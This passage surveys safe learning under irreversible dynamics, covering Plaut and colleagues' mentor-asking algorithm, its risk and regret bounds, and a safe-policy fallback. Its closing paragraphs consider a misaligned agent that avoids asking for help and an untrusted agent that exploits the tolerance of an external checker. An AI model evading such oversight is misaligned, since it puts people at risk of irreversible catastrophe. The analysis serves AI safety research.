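A running budget can't pay for an action that might end all future reward. For such actions, Plaut and colleagues have the agent ask a mentor, as described earlier. Their central assumption is *local generalization*, which says that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

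$$\big|\mu(s,\pi(s))-\mu(s,\pi(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

Here μ(s, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in situation s, π(s) is the mentor's action in that situation, and L is a constant. The right side grows with the distance between the two situations.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, an ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. The agent looks for a past situation, within a distance ε of the current one, in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. It takes that action if it finds such a situation and asks the mentor otherwise. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its predictions.

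A wrong action in a familiar situation adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, so the total added risk is at most Lε times the number of mistakes. If n numbers describe each situation, the algorithm sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), and the number of mistakes grows like T^(1/(2n+2)). The added risk then shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), while the number of requests for help grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, these rates give:

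| Numbers describing a situation | Requests for help | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 178,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

The agent must ask about every region of possible situations, and the number of regions rises steeply with n. The omitted factors would make the figures worse, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in the long run but not that it is practical.

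The same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the environment. Its regret grows at the same rate as its requests for help. Regret is measured against the mentor's own run from the same starting point, so a single disastrous move counts against the agent in every later round. An agent that learns from a poor mentor can satisfy the theorem and still perform poorly.

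The proof assumes that a mentor is always available, that the mentor's policy belongs to a known, learnable class, and that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment that casts doubt on the last assumption. In the coin game described earlier, with the coin moved, one of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, and several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better. An agent that has gone a long time without finding the coin is probably lost, so asking at random tends to get help to the agents that need it. This works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in this game.

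If there is no mentor, the agent can fall back on a policy it knows is safe. Plaut summarises a 2026 result by Liaw and Plaut for an agent that starts with one situation in which its usual policy works well. The agent tries that policy only in situations close enough to the familiar one and uses the safe policy everywhere else. Its average regret per round shrinks to zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and rewards have no sudden drops, such as at a cliff edge, as situations become less familiar.

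Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking for help, and intends the method for training agents, not for catching bad behaviour afterwards. The principal could instead decide when the agent must ask, using its own code to compare each proposed action with the mentor's past choices. Each action the code allowed would then add at most Lε to the risk, even if the agent were misaligned.

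But the limit on the number of mistakes comes from the learning algorithm. With one number per situation and a million rounds, ε is 0.001 and the algorithm makes about 32 mistakes, again leaving out constants and logarithms. If L is 1, an untrusted agent that chose wrongly in every familiar situation could add as much as 0.001 to the risk hundreds of thousands of times, which would make catastrophe almost certain. To prevent this, the principal would have to make ε so small that the agent had to send a request in nearly every situation, or let its own learning algorithm choose the action. Either way, the agent would have almost no discretion over actions that could be irreversible.
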